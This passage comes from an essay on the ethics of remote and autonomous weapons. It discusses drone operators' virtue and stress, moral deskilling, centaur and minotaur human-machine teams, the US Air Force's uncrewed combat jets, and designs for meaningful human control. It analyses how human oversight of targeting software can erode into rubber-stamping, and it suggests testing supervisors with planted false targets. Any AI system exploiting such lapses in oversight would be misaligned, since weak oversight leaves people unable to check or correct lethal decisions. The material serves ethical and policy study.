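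If the risk instead only has to exist over the war as a whole, snipers and submariners easily meet the condition, since the enemy hunts them and has killed many of them. But a drone crew in Nevada would meet it, and so have the right to kill, only while the enemy had missiles that could reach Nevada. It is hard to see why the morality of a strike in Afghanistan should depend on that.

The self-defence argument also leaves out the defence of others. If a drone crew destroys a mortar that is shelling infantry, the infantry are in danger even though the crew is not. The same is true of a police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker to protect the hostages, and few people think he should have to expose himself first. Mutual risk therefore works poorly as a condition for killing in an ordinary war. It has more force against attacks in places where none of the attacker's own soldiers or civilians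 are under threat. Those attacks need some other justification, whether a pilot or a computer carries them out.

### Courage, loyalty, honour and mercy at a desk

In *War without virtue?*, Robert Sparrow (2013) considers four qualities that armed forces try to build in their members, and asks what remains of each when a drone operator sits thousands of kilometres from the enemy. His argument does not depend on the idea that soldiers must earn a right to kill. He is concerned with character as well as behaviour. A courageous person overcomes fear in the right spirit and for a good cause, and also admires courage in others, so an operator could behave correctly for years without becoming courageous.

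Courage is the clearest case, because the operator faces no bodily danger and does not even need to be fit. One reply is that deciding to kill takes moral courage. Sparrow answers that surgeons, paramedics and rescue workers also make life-or-death decisions, so this kind of courage is not specifically martial. An operator who refuses an illegal order needs moral courage too, but probably less than a soldier in the field would. The system records everyone's actions, so commanders are more careful about what they order, and the operator is not terrified or surrounded by comrades who want revenge.

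Loyalty in war means accepting danger and hardship for others. The crew of a high-flying bomber depends on the mechanics and on one another to get home alive, but drone operators will get home whatever their colleagues do. They can still work long hours for their service out of loyalty, but civilians can do the same.

Honour depends partly on the opinion of people whose respect is worth having. For a soldier, these include the enemy and the civilians among whom he fights. Drone operators never meet either group, so they have only the approval of colleagues who do the same job. Many people feel that it is dishonourable to kill someone on a screen who cannot shoot back. Sparrow admits that this feeling is "remarkably hard to unpack", since war, unlike sport, does not have to be fair.

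Mercy requires compassion for a particular person, and Sparrow doubts that a video image conveys enough of the target's humanity to produce that compassion. Several people may also share the decision to attack, so no single operator is free to spare the target.

In *The Warrior Ethos* (2007), the British scholar Christopher Coker describes war as a vocation through which some people discover who they are, and worries about how much of that vocation will survive technological change. This explains why some soldiers resent drones, but it is a weak reason to reject them, because a less dangerous way of fighting does not wrong people merely by denying them the meaning they would have found in danger.

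People have long complained that new weapons make killing too easy. Pope Urban II tried to ban the crossbow in 1096, more than forty years before the Second Lateran Council did. Sparrow notes that people condemned the crossbow for allowing peasants to kill armoured knights, so the complaint may have been as much about social rank as about virtue. Gunpowder, artillery and aircraft each moved soldiers farther from their targets, and de Roucy-Rochegonde writes that each major step raised fears of dehumanisation. Soldiers continued to show courage despite these changes. Olsthoorn writes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* that the dominant view within the military is that drones are not very different from high-altitude bombers.

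Sparrow accepts much of the comparison. He even thinks some drone operators need more moral courage than gunners, because they see far more of what their weapons do. But artillery spotters can come under fire, bombers can crash and guns can explode. Long-range drones remove almost all of this danger. The historical record is therefore good evidence that fighters can be virtuous at a distance, but weaker evidence that they can be virtuous in complete safety, which very few had experienced before.

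### The reply that virtues adapt

The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick argued in 2015 that drone operators can show martial courage because they face psychological and moral dangers, and that medals may sometimes be appropriate. Sparrow (2015), in *Martial and moral courage in teleoperated warfare*, answered that people in other professions face the same dangers without being warriors. Kirkpatrick replied that the operators are engaged in combat, so the courage it demands is martial. Rebera and Wood call the exchange a deadlock, and the dispute is now largely about what the word "martial" means.

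Their own reply is more useful because they question Sparrow's picture of the ordinary soldier. Many soldiers fear disgrace, or failing their comrades, more than death. The psychologist Norman Dixon, who served in the Second World War, thought most men have more physical than moral courage. If so, armies have always had to train people to overcome more than the fear of injury, and drone operators still need part of that training. Loyalty does not require physical closeness either, since armies work hard to make recruits loyal to a regiment or a constitution.

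Rebera and Wood's example of mercy is Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier who surrendered to a Ukrainian drone in 2023. The crew suspected a trap and hesitated, and brigade officers conferred before ordering that he be taken prisoner. The pilot said afterwards that "even though he has killed our boys, I still felt sorry for him". One case cannot show how common such pity is, but it refutes the idea that a screen always prevents it. The case also shows a group deciding together to spare someone.

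A different reply is that the ethos has changed. Neil Renic, co-author of *Crimes of Dispassion*, describes how submarines, sniping and bombing gradually shifted it from accepting danger towards "combat responsibility", meaning professional restraint and obedience to the rules of war. Marcus Schulzke recommends that drone crews rely mainly on rules, because they are rested and safe enough to apply demanding rules and supervisors can check compliance more easily than character. Rebera and Wood object that rules need interpretation and that recognising an exception takes good judgement.

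This disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because, if being a good soldier means only following the rules, a machine that followed them more reliably would be a better soldier, and the warrior ethos would give no grounds for objecting to it. Renic does not go that far. He warns that technical ways of thinking about war weaken the "tragic imagination", an awareness that war is unpredictable and that some of its dilemmas have no solution.

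Rebera and Wood's most practical conclusion is that people should judge remote crews' decisions more strictly than those of infantry. A soldier under fire has an excuse for a hasty mistake that an operator working in safety usually lacks. On this view, remote crews do not need courage under fire, but people can reasonably expect them to show more of other virtues. That would be a good reason to base awards for drone crews on responsible decisions and not only on the effects of their actions.

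### What killing does to drone crews

Distress among drone crews bears on whether they take killing lightly. The evidence Sparrow found in 2013 was mostly anecdotal and mixed. Some reports described post-traumatic stress, while others described crews eager to attack and instructors who had to remind them that they were killing people and not just "shooting electrons".

Otto and Webber (2013), in *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, compared the US Air Force medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found no significant difference in the rate of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 operators, of whom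 47, or about 4.3%, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 5.5%. The paper cites rates of 10 to 18% among troops returning from deployment.

These results explain how Horowitz could report that drone pilots suffer as much as other pilots, while Heller, comparing them with soldiers in close combat, could report that they suffer much less. The choice of data also matters. The rate among drone operators in medical records had been below 1%, but some operators may hide their symptoms from doctors, perhaps for fear of losing their jobs.

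Most drone operators do not develop the disorder, but enough do to make the "Nintendo Medal" joke unfair. The figures do not measure how much of the distress comes from killing. IndustryWeek's *Pentagon Award to Recognize US Drone Operators* reported in 2016 that pilots complained of low morale and long hours as well as the psychological effects of killing remotely, and that the military was struggling to recruit and keep enough of them. Nor is distress a virtue, since a conscientious operator might sleep as well as a callous one, though for different reasons.

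### Operators whom the enemy hunts

Not all drone operators have been as safe as the one Sparrow describes. Some American crews in Afghanistan flew drones from forward bases and could come under mortar fire during a mission. Russian units hunt drone pilots in Ukraine, and Rebera and Wood note that these pilots work so close to the front that they are in almost constant danger of death.

These pilots clearly need physical courage. They depend on comrades to hide, supply and evacuate them, and they can give themselves away by mistake, so loyalty matters too. They see their targets on a screen, as the crews in Nevada do, but face much the same dangers as other soldiers near the front. Sparrow's argument therefore applies to people the enemy cannot reach, whatever weapon they use. It would apply equally to an officer who launches cruise missiles from a safe country.

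The war in Ukraine also shows that drone crews' safety can be temporary. Once drones became important, killing their operators became worth a great deal of effort, and crews that had worked in relative safety had to hide and move. A stronger enemy than the Taliban could force American crews to do the same. But the danger also gives armies a humane reason to automate, because keeping pilots at the front to preserve their courage would mean sacrificing them for an ideal.

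### Moral deskilling

None of this affects the argument from practice, which does not depend on soldiers being in danger. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013), which introduced the idea of moral deskilling to the debate on military automation, starts from Aristotle's view that people become virtuous by repeatedly doing what a virtuous person would do. Soldiers learn restraint by repeatedly deciding whether force is justified, with guidance from people who already judge well. Nobody can be reliably virtuous without moral skill, though skill is not enough, since someone may know the right thing and not do it. If machines make the decisions, soldiers will lose their moral skill through lack of practice, and eventually their virtue.

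Vallor thinks this would be a loss even if the machines made no mistakes. Ideals of military virtue restrain how soldiers treat civilians and sometimes one another. They also help soldiers live with what they have done and give society a reason to welcome them home. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference and hostility that met many veterans of Vietnam. An army of technicians tending excellent machines might commit fewer crimes but still lose this connection with the people it serves.

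Keeping a person on the loop does not solve the problem, because a supervisor as rushed as the Patriot crews has little time for moral thought and little chance to learn from the decision. Vallor gives the example of software launching counter-attacks against hackers while a human approves each one. That person could learn to judge whether a counter-attack is proportionate only by making many such decisions, which the software now makes.

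The disagreement is about how officers learn to make hard decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer decides on 100 possible attacks in each deployment, of which 95 are straightforward and 5 are hard. If software takes over the straightforward cases, the officer will have made 20 decisions after four deployments instead of 400, but will have faced the same 20 hard ones. If people learn mainly from hard cases, the officer has lost little and has gained time to think about them. If they need hundreds of ordinary cases to recognise an unusual one, the officer will be least prepared for the decisions that remain. Vallor's account of virtue as habit implies that the ordinary cases are needed, but only research on real officers could settle the question.

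In *Lethal autonomous weapons and the rise of violence without moral restraints*, Gökhan Güneysu defends Vallor against two criticisms. The ethicist Nigel Biggar expects soldiers to become "differently skilled", and Güneysu answers that a different skill can still be a lesser one. Guha and Galliott call military deskilling "speculatively observed", and he replies that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing, and that it would be natural for armies to follow. De Roucy-Rochegonde adds a similar finding, that regular GPS users make less use of the part of the brain that handles spatial memory.

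These comparisons make deskilling plausible but don't show that it has happened in an army. Navigating and judging whether to kill are very different abilities, and Vallor herself notes that computers have made many workers more skilled. Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling in Gaza, where Israeli soldiers mocked the dead and filmed themselves destroying buildings. But he describes deskilling as a slow process, and there had been little time for it to happen during the war. He also blames the army's rules of engagement, its culture and the great inequality between the two sides, and concedes that more research is needed on how much AI contributed. The soldiers in those videos were mostly on the ground, so they did not lack practice in making moral decisions.

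Their conduct points to a difficulty in the argument, which is that practice strengthens bad habits as well as good ones. A soldier whose comrades loot and whose officers look away will learn to loot. Soldiers learn virtue on the battlefield only if someone sets an example and corrects their mistakes, and an army that neglects this can lose its virtues even without drones or autonomous weapons.

Artillery is a partial test of Vallor's warning. Gunners have long fired at coordinates that other people choose, often without seeing the target, and armies did not collapse morally as a result. Observers and commanders made the judgements instead, so they still got the practice. The warning is most serious where nobody in the chain of command gets that practice. This could happen if software found the targets, weighed the harm to civilians and fired, which would be a larger change than artillery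 brought.

Vallor considers several remedies for deskilling. Armies could train software engineers in ethics, but she doubts that textbooks alone produce good judgement. Simulators might help, though a simulated death lacks the weight of a real one. She prefers to limit automation to situations where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to preserve practice elsewhere. A missile defence system would pass this test more easily than a drone that hunts infantry. She would also use AI to highlight morally important features of a scene, or to show soldiers how their decisions compare with the standards they profess. An army could try the last of these at little cost, and the records would help to show whether deskilling was happening.

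### The warrior ethos in Washington

The US defence leadership has promoted the warrior ethos and cheap drones at the same time. The Pentagon has sought large numbers of autonomous systems since at least August 2023, when it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of them. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, that aimed to give every squad small, expendable drones by the end of fiscal year 2026. That September he told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that he was restoring the "warrior ethos". In December the Pentagon set out a billion-dollar plan to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones, and manufacturers began competitive trials in February 2026.

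The two policies are compatible as long as squads fly the drones themselves. An infantryman who launches one from a trench is in danger and needs to be fit, so the tougher physical standards that Hegseth announced at Quantico make sense for him. They make much less sense for an operator in another country, and they are irrelevant to a drone that has no operator.

Hegseth and the critics of autonomous weapons also mean different things by the warrior ethos. At Quantico he promised to free soldiers from what he considered overbearing rules of engagement, and he had made deep cuts to the office for preventing harm to civilians. Sparrow counts mercy among the martial virtues and says it helps to distinguish warriors from mere killers. Vallor values military virtue largely because it motivates restraint. If the ethos consists only of toughness and lethality, soldiers have little reason to object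 to a machine that surpasses them in both.

### When nobody is flying

Sparrow limited his 2013 argument to remotely operated weapons, and most of the replies to him hold only for those weapons. Rebera and Wood discuss both drones and autonomous weapons, but their best example of virtue surviving in remote warfare is a pilot who felt sorry for a man on his screen. An autonomous drone has no pilot who could feel sorry, disobey an order or lie awake afterwards. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes this change as adding emotional distance to physical distance, since a machine could decide whom to attack without any human bearing the "moral burden".

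People are still involved in an autonomous attack, including the commander who orders the launch and the engineers who wrote the target description. A commander can show moral courage by refusing to send an autonomous weapon into a town, and can feel ashamed of sending one. But shame depends on knowing what happened. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Chasiv Yar is true, the people who launched those drones could not have known whether one of the dead had been trying to surrender, so they had nothing specific to be ashamed of.

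If the weapon can store or send video, recording every attack and making the commander watch it would restore some of that knowledge. This would not save the person killed, but it might affect the commander's next decision to launch. The operator would still have no chance to change his mind before the strike, which is the main loss in moving from remote control to autonomy. Exposing soldiers to danger would do little to make up for that loss, because an army could keep them at the front under the direction of an AI, where they would need courage but make few decisions of their own.

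## Who leads the team: humans directing machines or machines directing humans

Armies use the term "human-machine team" for a pilot who commands several drones, but it could equally describe soldiers who carry out a computer's instructions. Only the first arrangement keeps people at the centre of the decision to kill. Writers on the subject name the two arrangements after creatures from Greek myth. A centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body, so in a centaur team a person leads and machines supply strength and speed. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, so in a minotaur team a machine leads and people do the physical work.

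### Scharre's centaur

Paul Scharre, the former Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, introduced "centaur warfighting" in 2016. As Sparrow and Henschke summarise his reasoning in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), machines are good at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas. In most cases, a team that combines these strengths should therefore fight better than people or machines alone.

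Scharre's model is C-RAM, an American Gatling gun system that has defended against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs since 2010. Its radar and computer find and track incoming projectiles and control the gun. It can do all this without supervision, but American doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

C-RAM is an easy case for the centaur model, in which humans direct machines, because its usual targets are incoming munitions. The operator mainly has to know whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. A person in a team that attacks people has much more to judge. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that automation bias makes even C-RAM a minotaur, in which the machine directs the human. They give no figures on how often operators refuse to approve an engagement, but the experience of the Patriot crews makes the suspicion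 plausible.

Scharre took the image of the centaur from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people and programs played as partners, and for a time these pairs beat both people and programs playing alone. In *AI* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast debate with Sparrow, Scharre acknowledged that this period was over and that in chess "the human just gets in the way". War is less orderly than chess, and an enemy can do things that no rulebook lists, so human partners may remain useful for longer. But the example suggests that a centaur's advantage can be temporary. Scharre also argues that some tasks should stay with people even if machines do them better.

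### The argument for the minotaur

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke agree that people and machines will fight together, but expect machines to lead many of the teams. They argue that software has become good at tasks people find hard, such as planning and handling data, while robots still struggle with things a child can do. Robots cannot cope with rubble, forests, mud or snow. Armies need people to carry ammunition, build defences and clear buildings, and navies need them to load weapons and service engines. But software can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify targets faster than any person.

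Sparrow and Henschke think that military planners underestimate this difference because the best-known military robots fly, and a flying robot has few obstacles to avoid and nothing to pick up. They also answer Scharre's point that machines lack judgement about context. In some battles every enemy tank or submarine in an area is a lawful target, so a machine only has to recognise them.

Second, civilian businesses already use minotaurs. In Amazon's warehouses, software assigns each product a storage location and sends instructions to workers' handheld devices on what to collect. The storage pattern follows no order a person could learn, so the workers could not find the goods without the software. Many lorry drivers likewise follow routes chosen by an algorithm, which receives sensor data on their speed and driving. Companies adopted these arrangements mainly because a computer can plan a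 route more easily than a robot can drive it.

The third step concerns speed. If a computer can assign targets to guns faster than an officer can, an artillery unit gains by letting it do so while the crew tow, place and load the guns. The same could happen in the infantry. The US Army has sought software for soldiers' headsets that would detect targets, make tactical predictions and act as a "digital battlefield assistant". Officially the assistant would only advise. But it would draw on many more sensors than any soldier has, so a soldier who ignored it might endanger the rest of the squad. Sparrow and Henschke therefore expect its advice to become, in effect, orders.

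Finally, they argue that commanders may have a duty to accept machine direction of their troops. Commanders owe it to their troops not to expose them to needless danger, and machine direction could reduce friendly fire and destroy enemy weapons sooner. If the cause is just, there are also strong moral reasons to field the force most likely to win.

The warehouse comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because an enemy will try to make the software send soldiers to the wrong place, and a warehouse has no such adversary. The argument from speed is also stronger for some kinds of combat than for others. Shooting down a missile takes seconds, but Ramos's platoon in Khowst fought for 27 hours, and an officer in such a fight often has time to question a recommendation. A 2024 article from the British Army think tank behind Ares & Athena makes a broader claim, that attacks at machine speed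 will rapidly defeat any process that humans interrupt. The same article predicts that infantry will be digging trenches "long into the 21st century". Together, these predictions would produce the minotaur, with machines making the decisions and humans doing the physical work of fighting.

### What ground robots could do by 2026

The war in Ukraine tests the claim about robots' bodies. Ground robots there attacked bunkers and held an intersection, which is much more than one would expect from Sparrow and Henschke's account of robots in mud and rubble.

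But RAND found in April that people were steering most of them. A remote operator recognises the ditch and chooses a way round it, which Sparrow and Henschke considered the hardest part for a robot. People also load the weapons and make repairs. The premise therefore still holds fairly well for robots that must move and handle objects unaided.

Machines will not necessarily end up directing humans just because robots struggle to find their own way across a battlefield. Ukraine dealt with this weakness by connecting robots to human operators, forming "centaurs", or teams in which a human directs a machine. Remote control lets an army use robots before they can navigate on their own. Heavy jamming would make remote control less effective. An army that lost its links to its robots would need robots with better software or more people at the front, and a computer might direct those people.

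Israel's use of Lavender was closer to a minotaur, a team in which machines direct humans, although commanders had set the policy and the thresholds. Sparrow and Henschke allow for such mixed cases when they write that who leads depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. Lavender was in charge if the team is only the system and the officer approving names, but it was a tool for carrying out a human policy if the team includes headquarters.

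### Fighter pilots and their uncrewed partners

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with piloted fighters, are a more deliberate attempt to build a centaur, a team in which humans direct machines. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts to develop and produce the first of these aircraft, and arranged for six companies to compete to supply the software that carries out their missions.

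The pilot assigns the tasks. In one test, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an uncrewed jet (Breaking Defense, 2025). *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports a later flight in which the pilot directed an MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its route, fly patrols and carry out simulated attacks. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled one of Anduril's new jets from the cockpit for the first time, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave "high-level directives". The person in charge need not always be in the air, since the Air Force Materiel Command was evaluating portable command stations in August.

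The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release one. But in the same announcement, General Dale White says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

These two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a particular enemy aircraft and the uncrewed jet then decides how to attack it. They would conflict if the parameters were a type of aircraft, an area and a period of time, because the jet would then select the individual target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The strength of the human control therefore depends on what a pilot may put in the parameters, which the Air Force has not made public.

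Some of the evidence on how much a pilot can attend to is also secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reported in January 2025 that the Air Force had been planning for about two uncrewed aircraft per fighter. Major General Joseph Kunkel said that because fairly simple software had reduced the pilot's workload, tests and simulations now supported a larger number, which remains classified. The head of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said that one F-35 pilot could already control eight. If each of the eight needed a decision every two minutes, the pilot would face one every 15 seconds on average while flying a fighter.

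The software avoids this by making most of the smaller decisions. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and military operations, describes the general solution, in which people set the mission's purpose and limits, handle exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft do the rest. A pilot working this way still leads, but sees less of what the team is doing. If the software also decides what counts as an exception, it determines which problems the pilot hears about.

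The trials have mostly tested the aircraft rather than the pilot's judgement. Engineers first checked how a YFQ-44A handled with an inert missile attached, and then whether it carried out an operator's commands precisely in simulation. In July 2026 it fired an AIM-120 (AMRAAM) air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports a similar shot from the other design. A successful shot at a digital target shows that the missile and the command link work, but not whether a busy pilot would notice that the target was wrong.

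More realistic trials have begun. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, ordinary airmen rather than test pilots controlled the YFQ-44A in an exercise that refined procedures for deploying and maintaining it. The announcement does not report how attentive they were or what mistakes they caught. As of September 2026, according to Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, actual teaming trials were still to come. Brigadier General David Epperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that officials would use large exercises to study how human aviators respond and how software changes affect the "quarterback". They are right to study this, because a pilot who has learned how one supplier's software behaves may misread another's.

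On paper, then, the team is a centaur. But *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into "rubber-stamping" in realistic conditions. If the software began to propose targets and pilots approved nearly all of them, the team could become a minotaur without any change in the rules.

Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to keep relying on humans for physical work on land, where robots move badly, but robots fly well. An air force whose software outperformed its pilots would have little reason to keep them in the cockpit, and in the 2023 debate Sparrow guessed that piloted fighters had only a few generations left. Moscioni disagrees in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* and recommends keeping crewed aircraft until the end of the century. Even an aircraft with no pilot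 would need mechanics to refuel and rearm it, and Sparrow and Henschke count such crews as part of a "minotaur", their term for a team of humans directed by a machine.

### Moral entanglement

A pilot who leaves most decisions to software may still feel responsible for them, though many writers expect the opposite. Scharre, for example, suggested that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons took over the killing. Moral injury is damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their values. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress but centres on guilt and shame rather than fear.

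Alexander argues that people in a human-machine team may become morally "enmeshed" with the machine and feel the weight of what it does, even when they did not make the decision. He draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who regarded a tool and its user as a single "collective". When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour says the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. Alexander compares this with the Marine Corps creed in which a Marine says of his rifle, "We will become part of each other."

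He also cites studies of bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. The soldiers named their robots, sometimes held a kind of funeral for a destroyed one, and asked for a damaged robot to be repaired without replacing its parts so that it would remain the same individual. In rare cases they risked their lives to protect a robot.

Alexander's third argument concerns moral luck, which arises when people judge someone for an outcome he could not control. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child who runs into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but most people would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander thinks that someone who launches an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian may feel as the driver does, and so may an infantry commander if one of his Marines commits a crime when the commander cannot see him.

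Alexander's best argument is the lorry driver example, because it explains how people can feel guilt over an outcome they did not choose. Soldiers' affection for bomb-disposal robots is weak evidence about guilt over a machine that kills, because those robots saved their teams' lives. Latour's stick is also a weak comparison, because it does not choose which banana to hit. Alexander presents his argument as a theoretical exploration, and his only data come from drone crews, who still decide whether to fire. He wants more research, more ethical training, and a role for chaplains and mental health specialists in weapons policy.

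If he is right, the difference between centaurs and minotaurs matters for soldiers' mental health. The leader of a centaur bears the burden of a decision but can change it, while a gunner who loads shells for targets that software has chosen might bear the burden without that power. Alexander cites the ethicist Jai Galliott, who suggests that losing control over a lethal action could itself cause moral injury. The gunner's burden does not protect the people under fire unless his conscience leads him to stop loading.

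### Agency across the whole team

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations in Denmark, gives reasons to doubt that a human-machine team has a single leader. Bode defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that it is "distributed" across people and machines. It arises from their interaction, so nobody can find it by examining either alone. Programmers and data labellers influence what the software can recognise. The software then influences what an officer notices, and the officer's response affects what happens next.

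Bode criticises British and American military plans for assuming that humans will simply be in charge of machines. These plans tend to list what people and machines each do better, and divide the work accordingly. But giving a task to a machine also changes the person's job, and can create new weaknesses, such as a supervisor who stops paying attention. Many people and systems also interact at once. A fighter pilot might choose freely between two targets on a display after sensors on several aircraft and software from another company had determined that only those two would appear.

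Bode places each practice on a spectrum by how much room it leaves for human or machine agency. She proposes that armies map their own practices this way and decide where they can accept more machine agency. Sorting data, for instance, may be less of a problem than nominating targets. This approach is more realistic than the two mythical creatures, but it makes blame harder to assign, because anyone in a large network can point to someone else. Bode herself warns that the person in the loop may become a "moral crumple zone", and she still wants people to exercise real agency over decisions in war.

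Her spectrum does not include a way to measure where a team lies on it. How often the person agrees with the machine is a poor measure, because if a pilot accepts 98 of 100 proposed targets, the software may be very accurate or the pilot may not be checking. Testers could find out by planting ten wrong targets among the next 100. A pilot who rejects nine of them is making decisions, but a pilot who rejects only one is following the software, even if formally in charge.

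### May a machine send people to their deaths?

Sparrow and Henschke take the case for minotaurs seriously but find parts of it "profoundly troubling". One fear is that an AI commander would sacrifice soldiers to clear the way for a more valuable robot. They say that if the worry is about wasted lives, it is a doubt about how well the AI works, and evidence of battles won with fewer deaths should eventually settle it.

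Other objections would still apply despite such evidence. Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat one another merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier this respect. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree if he is subject to someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary because a machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons. That claim was easier to make in 2023 than in 2026, because general-purpose models can now explain a recommendation and respond to objections, although it is debatable whether this makes them answerable to a soldier.

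Sparrow and Henschke concede that human officers also use soldiers as means and have arbitrary power over them, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. But recruits who agree to obey officers have not necessarily agreed to obey software. Sparrow also raised a practical concern in the debate with Scharre, asking why anyone would join an army to be "fodder for the machines".

The two philosophers are left feeling that putting people under a machine's command expresses the idea that machines are more important than people, or at least better. They also imagine parents who want to know whom to blame after a machine has sent their child to die. They suspect the law would simply assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command.

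They set out three tasks for a society that decides to refuse minotaurs:

- **Build better robots.** If robots could work for long periods in rough terrain, armies would not need human bodies for that work. But the software this requires might also make AI a better commander.
- **Clarify the moral objection.** If it is wrong to let a machine give people orders, it is hard to see how it could be right to let a machine kill them. Anyone who rejects minotaurs may therefore have to reject many autonomous weapons too.
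- **Consider an international ban.** Governments would have to decide whether a ban on minotaur teams is feasible, and what to do if an enemy fields them anyway.

### A platoon that an AI commands

Better results would not satisfy the critics. Suppose an army compares two infantry platoons over 100 similar missions. An officer commands one, and an AI directs the other through the soldiers' headsets.

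| | Officer in command | AI in command |
|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers killed | 10 | 5 |
| Civilians killed by mistake | 8 | 4 |
| Average time to take a position | 3 hours | 1 hour |

An army that cared only about survival and efficiency would choose the AI, which would probably also do better on Heller's test of compliance with the law. Yet each of the humanist objections could still apply. The AI identifies people more accurately, but nobody at the scene considers whether to spare someone whom the law allows them to shoot. An enemy who learned to deceive the AI could misdirect the whole platoon at once, whereas thirty soldiers using their own eyes might not all make the same mistake. The officer who supervises the AI has the authority to stop it, but its instructions may arrive too quickly for him to examine.

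The arrangement treats both the person under attack and the soldier as things, one a mark on a display and the other a way of moving a rifle to the right place. The soldiers still need courage and loyalty, perhaps more than a drone operator does, but they get little practice in deciding when to use force. That lack of practice is the condition for moral deskilling.

A soldier pulls the trigger each time, so this platoon would contain no autonomous weapon, and a treaty that banned only such weapons would not affect it.

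Soldiers in a team led by an AI can refuse its orders, which gives the team one advantage over a drone with no pilot. A soldier who saw an unsuspecting enemy, as the British did at Anzio, could ignore the headset and lower his rifle. Sparrow and Henschke's account implies that this would be rare, because soldiers would trust the AI and fear endangering their comrades by defying it. An army could make refusal easier by promising not to punish it and by giving soldiers time to look for themselves. That would reduce the speed, and possibly the number of lives saved, that made AI command attractive.

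## Designing human control into a combat team: three proposals compared

Giving soldiers time to look for themselves is one way to keep people in charge of a human-machine team. Designers and officials have proposed three broader approaches, which differ mainly in when a person makes the decisions:

- **Meaningful human control:** a supervisor judges each attack while the mission is under way.
- **Meaningful human command:** a commander sets binding limits beforehand, and the machines choose their own actions within them.
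- **Certification:** testers approve a system for defined uses before any commander receives it.

An invented mission helps show how the proposals differ. At dawn an army sends twelve armed drones to find and destroy enemy vehicles in a strip of farmland six kilometres long and four wide. Jamming makes radio contact intermittent. A village lies at one end, and its residents may walk or drive into the area at any time. One person supervises all twelve drones.

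### Control during the mission

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that most definitions share. The operator has proper training and receives clear information from the weapon. The operator can intervene and has time to do so. The weapon is predictable and well tested. Somebody is accountable for the weapon from design to disposal.

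In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) give a stricter rule. People must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision only after a person has made it. They admit that the boundary between making a decision and carrying it out is blurred. An unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to making a decision than a guided torpedo, which only carries one out.

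In the invented mission, a drone that finds a vehicle that may be a target sends the supervisor a picture, the location and the software's estimate of what the vehicle is. The supervisor then decides whether to attack. The approval covers only that vehicle and expires after 30 seconds, because a family could walk up to the vehicle after the supervisor gives it. If the link fails before the supervisor answers, the drone does not fire.

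This design needs an interface that shows the target's surroundings, a link that can carry video, and a command that aborts an attack. The drone also needs its own abort rule in case the link fails during its final approach, such as turning away if its camera detects a person beside the vehicle. A recording of what the supervisor saw would let investigators judge the decision fairly.

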